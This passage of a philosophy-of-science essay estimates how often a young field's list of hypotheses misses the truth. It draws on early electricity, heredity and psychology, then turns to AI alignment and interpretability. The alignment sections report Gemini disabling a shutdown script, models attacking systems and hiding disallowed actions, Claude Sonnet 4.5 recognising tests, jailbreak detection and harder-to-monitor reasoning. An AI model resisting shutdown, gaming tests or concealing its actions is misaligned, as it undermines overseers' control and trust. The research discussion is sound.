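If the obstacles to a complete list of hypotheses differ from field to field, as Magnus thinks, a single rate for all of science is of little use to people working in a new field. They have few past theories of their own to count, so they have to borrow a rate from older sciences, and their estimate depends on which sciences they choose.

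### One study, several failure rates

The same difficulty arises within a single small data set. Take a famous study reporting that people who chose to take vitamin E had less heart disease. Ioannidis's 45 famous clinical studies suggest at least three estimates of the chance that later research will contradict or weaken it:

- 31%, because 14 of all 45 studies ran into such problems
- 83%, because 5 of the 6 nonrandomized studies did
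- 100%, because all 3 of the vitamin E studies did.

This is the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, and failure rates differ between them. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But the narrowest class here has only three members, and there are several ways to narrow a class. For example, "nonrandomized studies" and "vitamin E studies" overlap, but neither contains the other.

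A theory can also belong to several classes at once. In 1905, Mendel's theory of heredity was a biological theory that scientists had been discussing for only five years, was based on counting the results of experiments, and had eminent opponents. A historian could calculate a turnover rate for the class of theories sharing any one of these features, but we have no reason to expect the rates to agree.

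### What makes a past failure relevant

The philosopher John Norton thinks a frequency found in past cases can be applied to a new case only if some fact about the subject connects them. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can expect all bismuth to do so, because samples of a chemical element share their physical properties. The same inference fails for wax, because different waxes are different mixtures. In *Inductive Skepticism in Scientific Antirealism*, Norton (2026) objects that no such fact supports the pessimistic induction. He relies on *Historical Inductions Meet the Material Theory*, in which the philosopher Elay Shech found no method shared by all the sciences, and no traits common to all scientists, that would justify projecting old failures onto present theories.

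One candidate that may deserve more credit is that people in every period can think of only so many alternatives. According to Brett Park's 2021 handout on the paper, Shech replies that limited imagination doesn't guarantee that there are alternatives to miss. This reply is weaker against an estimate of the unlisted share, because that estimate concerns only false theories.

Shech allows a local pessimistic induction for some medical studies, and Ruhmkorff explains why medicine is a better case for one. Research methods changed little over the period that Ioannidis covered, and Ioannidis identified likely causes of the errors, such as small samples and searches through many variables for a significant result. A new study with the same weaknesses therefore resembles the failed ones in the features that probably caused their errors.

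Norton advises judging each science by its evidence. In *Small-r realism* (2026), he contrasts ordinary chemistry, which has very strong support, with theories of quantum gravity, which he considers speculative. He gives history a secondary role, as a reason for caution. That role seems right for chemistry, but the evidence in a young field is usually thin, so the history of other fields should count for more there.

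### Matching the method or matching the difficulty

Elliott (2023), in *How and Why to Localise the Scientific Realism Debate*, treats a historical induction as a test of a method's track record, and describes two mistakes in applying it. The first is mixing topics. If Megan is a chess grandmaster who always gives bad directions, that is no reason to ignore her advice about chess. The second is mixing methods. If John lies and Mary is honest, their combined record is little help in deciding whether to believe Mary.

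Elliott describes a dispute over how narrow the comparison should be. Some philosophers would draw separate conclusions for separate disciplines, while Seungbae Park would judge every theory individually. Park points out that methods and subject matter also change within a discipline, so the reasons for splitting up science are reasons for splitting up physics too. But if every theory is judged individually, no theory has a track record. Leah Henderson objects that people could then no longer defend a piece of reasoning by showing that similar reasoning had worked before.

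As a compromise, Elliott groups cases by the method scientists used and the type of difficulty they faced, whatever the discipline. The difficulties include objects that nobody can observe directly, unfamiliar subject matter, concepts whose consequences are hard to work out, and subjects that change when people study them. As an example of the last, Elliott cites the philosopher Ian Hacking's account of multiple personality disorder, which became much more common once the diagnosis was widely known.

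Elliott thinks that whether scientists miss a hypothesis depends more on how unfamiliar the subject is than on whether it can be observed. Nobody saw the first animals, but either all animals descend from one common ancestor or they do not, so there is no third hypothesis to miss. By contrast, Darwin, Galton and August Weismann all missed alternatives to their theories of heredity when the subject was still new. A subject can become familiar over time, as heredity did. If Elliott is right, a new field that studies something unlike anything people already understand should start with a higher probability for the catch-all than an old field does.

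In *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, Roush gives more weight to methods. She accepts that a bad record can be a reason for doubt, because people's confidence should match their reliability. If you adopt a forecaster's 30% chance of rain, but it rains on 60% of the days with that forecast, you should raise your estimate to 60%. But the record has to be yours or that of someone who uses similar methods. She argues that earlier scientists lacked randomized experiments, modern statistics and computers, so their failures do not show that today's scientists are equally unreliable.

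We can also judge a method's reliability without a track record, by examining how it works. Roush counts one method as better than another if it is more likely to catch some errors and no less likely to catch any others. She also thinks scientists have learned to rule out large classes of theories without stating each one, which would directly weaken Stanford's argument.

Roush accepts that old failures would still count against a new theory if scientists replaced the old one without changing their methods in any relevant way, because the new theory's supporters would then be no more reliable than the old one's. She argues that special relativity differs because earlier physicists had mostly assumed that the speed of light varies with the observer's motion, while Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tested that assumption.

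A pessimist can reply by changing the reference class to scientists who had just improved their methods. Many past scientists fit that description, and some of them still accepted false theories. Roush answers that each change of method breaks the induction from the generation before. That blocks an inference from one generation to the next, but a historian could still count how often communities with newly improved methods accepted false theories, and today's scientists are such a community.

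Elliott's and Roush's criteria can lead to different comparisons for a young field. A field founded today can use modern statistics from its first year, so its methods resemble those of other recent sciences. But its difficulties may resemble those of electrical research in 1740 if its subject is unfamiliar and its researchers disagree about basic concepts.

### Electricity before Franklin

Thomas Kuhn made early electrical research a standard example of an immature science in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He used "paradigm" for an achievement that gives scientists shared theory, methods and standards for judging answers. A preparadigmatic field has none of these. In the first half of the eighteenth century, Kuhn wrote, there were nearly as many views about the nature of electricity as there were important experimenters.

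He sorted them into three groups by the effects they took as basic:

- Some began with the way rubbed amber or glass attracts light objects. They explained it by an effluvium, a thin substance that the rubbed body gives off, and tended to treat repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound.
- Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic.
- Others began with conduction, which Stephen Gray discovered in 1729 when he sent electricity along hundreds of feet of thread. They thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through some materials.

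Each group could explain its own favorite effects but had trouble explaining those the other groups favored. Because researchers didn't agree on which facts mattered, they collected them rather haphazardly, and anyone who wrote a book had to argue for the field's foundations again.

Some researchers who thought of electricity as a fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores enough electricity to give a severe shock. Benjamin Franklin explained the jar in 1747 by proposing that there is one electric fluid, and that charging the jar moves fluid from one side of the glass to the other without creating any. His theory never quite explained why two bodies that both lack fluid repel each other, but it explained enough of the rest that most researchers adopted it and moved on to more specialized experiments.

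*Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002) reports that historians' understanding of the period has changed significantly since Kuhn wrote. The French physicist Jean-Antoine Nollet, for instance, already had a large following in the 1740s for his theory that streams of electric matter flow into and out of charged bodies. The line between a field with a paradigm and one without may therefore be less sharp than Kuhn's account implies.

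In the usual debate about realism, philosophers have had little reason to study a field's first decades. Laudan's list includes the effluvium theory of static electricity, but realists who defend only mature sciences can fairly set it aside. Philosophers have therefore argued at length over Fresnel's ether and hardly at all over how often theories fail in those early decades, which is the figure someone in a young field would want.

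### Twelve early theories

Nobody seems to have measured that figure. Turnover is hard to define for a field without an accepted theory, because there is nothing for a new theory to replace. Elliott notes that none of the theories of heredity Stanford discusses won wide acceptance. A historian can still trace what became of each school's central claim, and the table shows this for some of the main theories in three fields.

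| Field | Theory | Date | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Effluvia from rubbed bodies (Gilbert) | 1600 | Abandoned |
| Electricity | Two kinds of electricity (Du Fay) | 1733 | Kept, as positive and negative charge |
| Electricity | Opposite streams of electric matter (Nollet) | 1745 | Abandoned |
| Electricity | A single electric fluid (Franklin) | 1747 | Conservation of charge kept, fluid abandoned |
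| Heredity | Mendel's factors | 1866 | Kept, with many additions |
| Heredity | Particles from every part of the body (Darwin) | 1868 | Abandoned |
| Heredity | Germ plasm (Weismann) | 1892 | Separate germ cells kept for most animals, theory of development abandoned |
| Heredity | Fixed shares from each generation of ancestors (Galton) | 1897 | Abandoned |
| Heredity | New species arise in single jumps (de Vries) | 1901 | Abandoned as the usual process |
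| Psychology | Experience is built from elementary sensations (Titchener) | 1898 | Abandoned |
| Psychology | Gestalt theory (Wertheimer, Köhler) | 1912 | Rules of visual grouping kept, theory of the brain abandoned |
| Psychology | Behaviorism (Watson) | 1913 | Findings about learning kept, ban on mental states abandoned |

Scientists abandoned six of the twelve theories and kept only part of another four. The failure rate is 50% if partial survival counts as success and 83% if it does not. The twelve are well-known theories, not a random sample, so both figures are rough indications at best.

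Early genetics also shows that a dispute between schools can end without either being simply wrong. From about 1900, the biometricians, who studied continuous traits such as height, opposed the Mendelians, who studied traits that come in distinct types. Mendel's factors seemed unable to produce smooth variation, but if ten factors affect a trait and each comes in three combinations, there are 3^10, or about 59,000, possible combinations. Herman Nilsson-Ehle made a similar calculation, and in 1918 Ronald Fisher showed mathematically that many Mendelian factors together would produce the biometricians' results. The Mendelians had listed the right hypothesis years before anyone worked out enough of its consequences to settle the dispute.

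Psychology has been slower to settle on a theory. Behaviorists dominated it in the United States for about thirty years. According to Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction*, behaviorism fell from favor because it could not capture the richness of mental life. Psychologists turned to theories of how the mind processes information in the 1950s and 1960s, but they still have no single theory comparable to modern genetics.

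At most one of several incompatible theories can be true, so high failure rates like these do not show that the true theory was usually missing from those proposed. Young fields have many competing schools, so their theories would fail more often than those of mature fields even if their researchers were just as good at thinking of the right answer.

Estimating the probability of the catch-all requires a count of questions instead. In 1740 nobody had proposed that electrifying a body only moves charge from place to place, though Du Fay had stated part of the modern account. In 1890 Mendel's theory was in print, but biologists were not discussing it. Both lists therefore lacked the central idea that later scientists adopted. Psychology's 1920 list can't be checked because there is no agreed answer. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they give no support to the idea that a young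 field's first list will usually be complete.

All three fields also survived, and histories that trace a modern science back to its origins leave out the fields that did not. Franz Mesmer's animal magnetism, a supposed healing fluid, attracted many followers in the 1770s and 1780s. In 1784 a French royal commission that included Franklin found that patients reacted when they merely believed they were being magnetized. Phrenology, which claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, had its own societies and journals in the 1820s. Suppose that the true hypothesis was on the early list in 6 of 12 fields that matured but only 1 of 8 that did not. A historian who looked only at the fields that matured would report 50%, when the figure for all 20 is 35%.

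### Pulling a young field's rate towards the average

Statisticians have a compromise between giving every field the same rate and relying on each field's own few cases. They call it partial pooling. If x is the number of failures among n cases in a field and μ is the average rate across comparable fields, the estimate is

estimated rate = (x + k × μ) ÷ (n + k)

Here k is the weight of the average, measured in cases, so with k at 10 the average counts as much as ten cases from the field itself. In Ioannidis's data, the raw rate of 83% for nonrandomized studies would fall to 51%, because that rate is based on only six studies. The rate for the 39 randomized trials would rise only from 23% to 25%.

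The same formula works for missing hypotheses. Suppose historians studied many young fields and found that, on average, the early list of hypotheses lacked the right answer for half of the questions. A new field would start with an estimate of one half and update it as its own questions were settled, again with k at 10.

| Questions in the new field whose answer was missing from the early list | Raw rate | Estimated rate |
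|---|---|---|
| No questions settled yet | None | 50% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 62% |
| 12 of 15 | 80% | 68% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 77% |

The right value of k depends on how much fields really differ. If τ is the standard deviation of their true rates, a common choice is

k = μ × (1 − μ) ÷ τ² − 1

A standard deviation of 15 percentage points gives a k of about 10. If it were only 5 points, k would be 99, and finding the answer missing in all three cases would raise the estimate only from 50% to 51%. If it were 25 points, k would be 3, and the same finding would raise the estimate to 75%. Three case histories are far too few to measure the standard deviation, so anyone using the method today would have to guess it.

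Partial pooling makes the reference class problem less severe because nobody has to choose between a class of thousands and a class of three, but someone still has to decide which fields belong in the average. Historians could use Elliott's and Roush's criteria to give more weight to fields with similar methods and similar difficulties, or to calculate how the rate varies with methods and difficulties. Before any of the new field's questions are settled, the estimate is the average, and it is very uncertain. With an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 points, the field's true rate could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

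The field's own early record can also be misleading. The first questions settled tend to be those whose answers were already on the early list of hypotheses, which makes that list look more complete than it was.

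## Whether the rates carry over to AI alignment

AI alignment is a young field that has settled very few questions. Its researchers study how AI systems could come to act against people's intentions and how to prevent it. *Alignment*, the page of a research team at Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the aim as ensuring that future models "remain helpful, honest, and harmless." Much of the difficulty is that researchers can only experiment on the models they have now.

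### Three things that could be missing

In alignment, "the right hypothesis is unlisted" could mean any of the following:

- Nobody has stated the way a future system will actually go wrong.
- Nobody has stated a method that would keep the system safe.
- The field's basic concepts are wrong, so its questions have no right answer in the terms researchers now use.

Unlike rival theories, several kinds of AI failure can be real at once. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* contrasts two ways a system might fail. It might systematically pursue goals nobody intended, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. A system could do both at different times, and some failures seem to be neither. Google DeepMind researchers gave their model Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of math problems and warned it that it would shut down before the end. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. According to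 *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by the company's interpretability team, the model's written reasoning showed that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

There may be no working method for controlling a very capable AI. Inventors drew up many designs for perpetual motion machines, and all of them failed because no such machine is possible. Similarly, if every listed method for controlling AI would fail, it doesn't follow that an unlisted one would succeed.

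A list of hypotheses can look complete and still omit the right one if it uses the wrong concepts. A chemist who asked how much phlogiston a metal contained could list every possible amount, and none would have been right.

The historical record consists mostly of explanations, so its rates carry over best to explanatory questions, such as why a model behaves as it does. The rate at which trials overturn medical practices may be a closer comparison for safety methods, because the question there is also whether something works.

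### What people infer from "preparadigmatic"

Alignment researchers often apply Kuhn's word "preparadigmatic" to their own field but draw different conclusions from it. *There is no royal road to alignment*, an essay by a philosopher of science, concludes that there is no shortcut around building and testing models. It also suggests that alignment may feel unique mainly to the people inside it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that people often apply the label to research on the inner workings of neural networks, and argues that philosophers could help with that field's unsolved problems.

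A commenter on an online forum was harsher, writing that more than 80% of the field's intellectual output will almost certainly be discarded, and that even this is arguably a best case for a preparadigmatic field. The commenter concluded that outsiders should be slow to trust the field.

The commenter treats the 80% as part of what the word means, not as the result of a count. It happens to be close to the 83% of early theories in electricity, heredity and psychology that did not survive intact, but that figure covers twelve famous theories, while the commenter was talking about everything a field produces. Even an accurate figure would be little help in estimating the probability of a missing hypothesis, because a field with many competing proposals will discard most of them even if the right one is among them.

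Another forum participant thinks the label is overrated and that researchers would learn more from complex engineering, such as the Apollo program. The participant argues that Kuhn's ideas have little clear evidence behind them apart from his own case studies. Kuhn also wrote mostly about sciences whose members can disagree about what progress is, whereas people in AI safety want to build a superintelligent system that is good for humanity and disagree mainly about how. The participant also thinks theories of AI agents will probably be messy, like biology, so most of the work may come after researchers understand the broad outline.

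This seems right about the goal, but an engineering project can still have an incomplete list of possible failures. Apollo's engineers already had the physics they needed but not a full list of the ways a rocket could fail, and they extended that list by testing. Adam Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, describes engines that blew up and metal sheets that warped in simulated space temperatures, and credits the Moon landings largely to relentless testing and repair. He doubts that anyone could safely work this way with a very powerful AI, since the first bad failure might be a catastrophe. If he is right, the engineering comparison is a reason to worry more about unlisted failures.

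### Does interpretability already have a paradigm?

The label has been most controversial in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks compute their answers. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* argues that a paradigm should accurately cover many seemingly different cases and be easy to build on, and that the field does not meet this standard.

Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, replied that the field has had a paradigm all along. It took nearly all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and from earlier research on brain-like networks. Neuroscientists already looked for the stimuli that make a neuron fire most strongly and switched off parts of a brain to see what changed.

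Within this paradigm Sharkey sees two "waves". From about 2012 to 2021, researchers mostly studied individual neurons, but had trouble with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The most famous one, in an image-recognition network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. From 2022 the leading explanation was superposition, meaning that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so several features must share a neuron. Researchers then used a second network to separate the features. By mid-2025 Sharkey thought this approach was in crisis too. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature, and features that looked basic split into smaller ones when researchers gave the second network a larger dictionary of features.

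In the replies, Adam Shai suggested that people who say "preparadigmatic" usually mean that the field has no good paradigm, and asked whether the distinction should change what anyone does. Sharkey thought it probably shouldn't, and accepted that the field could count as preparadigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning. Another commenter found some of the parallels with neuroscience superficial, since nearly every science tests a thing by increasing or decreasing it.

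A field can have a paradigm and still have an incomplete list of hypotheses, as Ptolemy's astronomers did. Sharkey's history is more useful for showing where the missing ideas were. Neuroscientists had described neurons with mixed responses since perhaps 1998, and the idea behind superposition goes back to perhaps 1997, but interpretability researchers did not seriously take up the problem until about 2018. Another commenter complained that they also ignored published work on explainable AI that discussed many of the same difficulties. Some of the ideas missing from this field's list had therefore already been published in neighboring fields, which is a reason to expect a lower unlisted share than the field's own papers would suggest.

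### Six programs and claims since 2014

Nobody has followed a fair sample of alignment ideas forward from a fixed date. The table instead covers six well-known ideas and is based, where possible, on what their own supporters now say.

| Program or claim | Prominent from | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical theory of intelligent agents | 2014 | Leading advocates have given up on it, by a colleague's account |
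| Capable AI will pursue unintended goals but behave well while it is weak | 2014 | Disputed |
| Train AI on human judgements, then use AI to help supervise stronger AI | 2017 | Kept |
| Complete reverse-engineering of neural networks | 2021 | No longer the main aim of two leading teams |
| Superposition explains polysemantic neurons | 2022 | One of its originators has withdrawn it for an early, influential network |
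| Sparse autoencoders reveal a model's true concepts | 2023 | One leading team has given up this hope; the tool survives |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, was the best-known organization working on the mathematical program. In a comment on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a researcher recalls that the institute, Paul Christiano and a few others were trying to make fundamental progress in understanding intelligence. The researcher still thinks such progress is plausible, but writes that Yudkowsky and various others no longer do.

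The claim about unintended goals is associated with Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Some critics say today's language models are evidence against it because they do what people want without seeming to seek power. The claim's defenders answer that Bostrom expected weak systems to behave well. If both sides predicted good behavior at this stage, observing it does little to settle the dispute.

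Human feedback with AI assistance has lasted best. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* called it the closest thing to a plausible plan, but also "underwhelmingly unambitious", and said it might well not work. Researchers are still extending it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that investigate a deliberately misaligned model. The agents did better with a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text. Continued use shows that the approach is productive, but not that it will work on systems much more capable than the people using it.

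### Abandoning a program without refuting a theory

Work on sparse autoencoders shows that a research program can shrink without anyone refuting the theory behind it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that these entries would match the model's own concepts.

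In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the dictionary entries helped to detect harmful requests. Some requests included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, and the final test used jailbreaks that were not in the detectors' training data. The researchers expected a detector based on a few entries to do well on these, because it had fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all the raw numbers.

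The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector with one dictionary entry could not fit the training examples. One with about 20 entries fitted them but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising.

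The experiment counted against a prediction about detectors but did not show why the prediction failed. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, or it may have one that the autoencoder missed. Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to basic research on the method and suggested that the field had invested too much in it, but they said it was still useful for exploring data. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool.

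Researchers have pulled back from the larger aim of understanding networks completely for similar reasons. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of this aim is probably dead. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and researchers need to find out why. Newer models also do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning catches less. These are good reasons to change priorities, but they are not evidence that networks have no understandable mechanisms.

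The retreat also did not depend on a hypothesis nobody had thought of. As with most medical reversals, people had recognized from the start that the approach might disappoint. One critic commented on the DeepMind essay that the outcome was entirely foreseeable, and that he had left interpretability off a 2021 list of research problems for that reason.

Superposition is closer to a theory in the ordinary sense, and one of the people who introduced it now thinks the original evidence was a mistake. In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. In autumn 2026, Cammarata wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the circuit, because no later part of the network recovers the car from those neurons. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second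 example. He attributes the network's confusing neurons to flaws in its design and to weak tools for studying it.

His replacement is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one function and develops related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata says the idea first appeared in a forgotten subsection of a 2021 paper he helped write. If he is right, the better explanation was in print before superposition became dominant, but hardly anyone was considering it, as with Mendel's theory in 1890.

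Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis, and others have only begun to respond. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) praises related results from Cammarata's company, Goodfire, but points out that nobody knows whether they apply to the big AI companies' private designs.

If every retreat in the table counts as a failure, four of the six theories failed, or 67%. If only a refuted theory counts, superposition is the only candidate, and only for one network by one researcher's account, so the rate is at most 17%. Neither figure is a usable rate, because three of the six cases come from interpretability and are connected, since sparse autoencoders were the main hope for understanding networks completely.

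### A changing subject and uneven feedback

The planets moved in the same way for Ptolemy and Copernicus, but alignment researchers study systems that companies redesign every year, so a finding can go out of date without ever having been wrong. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. After he made design changes that have since become common, keeping the training data and model size the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Monitoring models through their written reasoning, however, has become harder. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

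A count of replaced findings would therefore mix mistakes with findings that became outdated because the thing being studied changed. Using a hazard rate from physics would probably overstate how long alignment findings last. Counting every outdated finding as an error would make researchers seem wrong more often than they are.

Feedback on current models is fast. The DeepMind team tries to find out within two weeks whether a research direction is working. But fast feedback can mislead. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehavior fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests, an explanation the researchers already had on their list and could check. When they weakened the model's internal representation of being in a test, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

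There is no such check yet for much more capable systems. Shimi points out that geologists and evolutionary biologists can't observe their subject directly either, but they have time to wait for better evidence. In 2022 he claimed that the dangerous phenomenon did not exist yet. That claim needs some revision, because the incidents Lindsey describes are real examples of unwanted behavior, though they come from models that people could stop. A claim about far more capable systems could survive for decades simply because nobody can test it, as Ptolemy's did before the telescope.

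AI speeds up alignment research, which affects the two parts of the estimate differently. Agents can run many experiments on known hypotheses, which should expose mistakes sooner and lower the failure rate. But if they mostly test known rivals, they will remove the mistakes whose corrections were already listed, so the truth will be unlisted for a larger share of the mistakes that remain. AI might also propose new hypotheses, but how much that helps depends on whether the models miss the same hypotheses as their users. Researchers have also shown that a misaligned model can sabotage alignment work it is asked to help with.

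### Why the growth argument proves too much

Fahrbach's argument from the growth of science would make alignment look surprisingly mature. If work in a field doubles every two years, the share done in the last ten is

1 − 1/2^5 ≈ 97%

If the amount of alignment work doubled every two years, a claim from 2016 would have survived as large a share of its field's work as a theory from 1910 had survived of all science by 2010. If it doubled every four years, the share would still be 82%. Parts of the field have grown faster than either rate. Wiblin says interpretability went from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, while doubling every two years would have multiplied their number by less than six.

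Superposition became the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons in 2022. If the total work in the field doubles every two years, three-quarters of the work done by 2026 came after that. Even after all that work, Cammarata withdrew his support in 2026 for the original case for superposition, which rested on evidence he had helped find.

A share of the total also doesn't show how small the total is. One forum author used rough estimates from chatbots to put all alignment and safety work so far at about 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, compared with about 3.5 million for rocketry up to the end of Apollo. Even a large error in these estimates would leave alignment with far less work behind it. Fahrbach's later version avoids the absurd result because it protects only extremely well-tested theories, and no general theory of how advanced AI will behave has been tested that well. Growth therefore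 gives no reason to exempt alignment from the failure rates of other young fields.

### A worked range

Alignment has no accepted theory of what will mainly cause the first serious failure of an AI far more capable than today's. The two-factor formula, which multiplies a theory's failure rate by the unlisted share, therefore uses the leading hypothesis in place of an accepted theory.

The ranges given here for the failure rate and the unlisted share are judgements, not measurements. Early theories in electricity, heredity and psychology suggest a failure rate of about 0.5 to 0.8, depending on whether theories that partly survived count as failures. An unlisted share of 0.2 would suit a field whose missing ideas are mostly known rivals or borrowings from neighboring fields, while 0.8 would suit a field facing something unlike anything people understand.

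| Failure rate | Unlisted share 0.2 | Unlisted share 0.5 | Unlisted share 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The result ranges from 0.10 to 0.64, and most of that spread comes from the unlisted share. With the other input held at its middle value, varying the failure rate moves the result between 0.25 and 0.40, while varying the unlisted share moves it between 0.13 and 0.52. Someone who thinks the leading hypothesis is much better than a typical early theory might put its failure rate as low as 0.2, which would extend the range down to 0.04 and make the two inputs about equally important.

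AI alignment has answered too few questions to tell us much about how often the right explanation is missing from the working list. Three questions about existing models have at least tentative answers: why Gemini resisted shutdown, why Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed its tests, and why InceptionV1's neurons looked incoherent. The answer was arguably missing from the list only for the neurons. If partial pooling gives a borrowed average of 50% the weight of ten cases, one in three becomes an estimate of 46%. No questions about systems far beyond today's have been settled, so the estimate for them stays at the borrowed average.

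The same table does not cover every failure that might be missing from the list, because new kinds can appear with each generation of models. If each generation had a 10% chance of introducing a serious kind of failure that nobody had described, the chance of at least one appearing within five generations would be 41%. The probability that an unlisted safety method would work also depends on the chance that any method would work at all.

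Wrong basic concepts affect the table through the unlisted share. Suppose that when the leading hypothesis is false, there is a probability c that the field's concepts are wrong too, in which case none of the listed rivals can be right. If the concepts are sound, suppose the truth is unlisted only 20% of the time. The unlisted share is then

c + (1 − c) × 0.2

This gives 0.2 if c is zero, 0.5 if c is 3/8 and 0.8 if c is 3/4. Most of the disagreement about the final number can therefore come from whether people think terms such as "goal" and "feature" refer to anything real in these systems. Interpretability researchers have not agreed on the basic unit of a neural network. Sharkey proposes mechanisms that may extend across many layers of parameters as the unit, while Cammarata, who works at the same company, would start with neurons.
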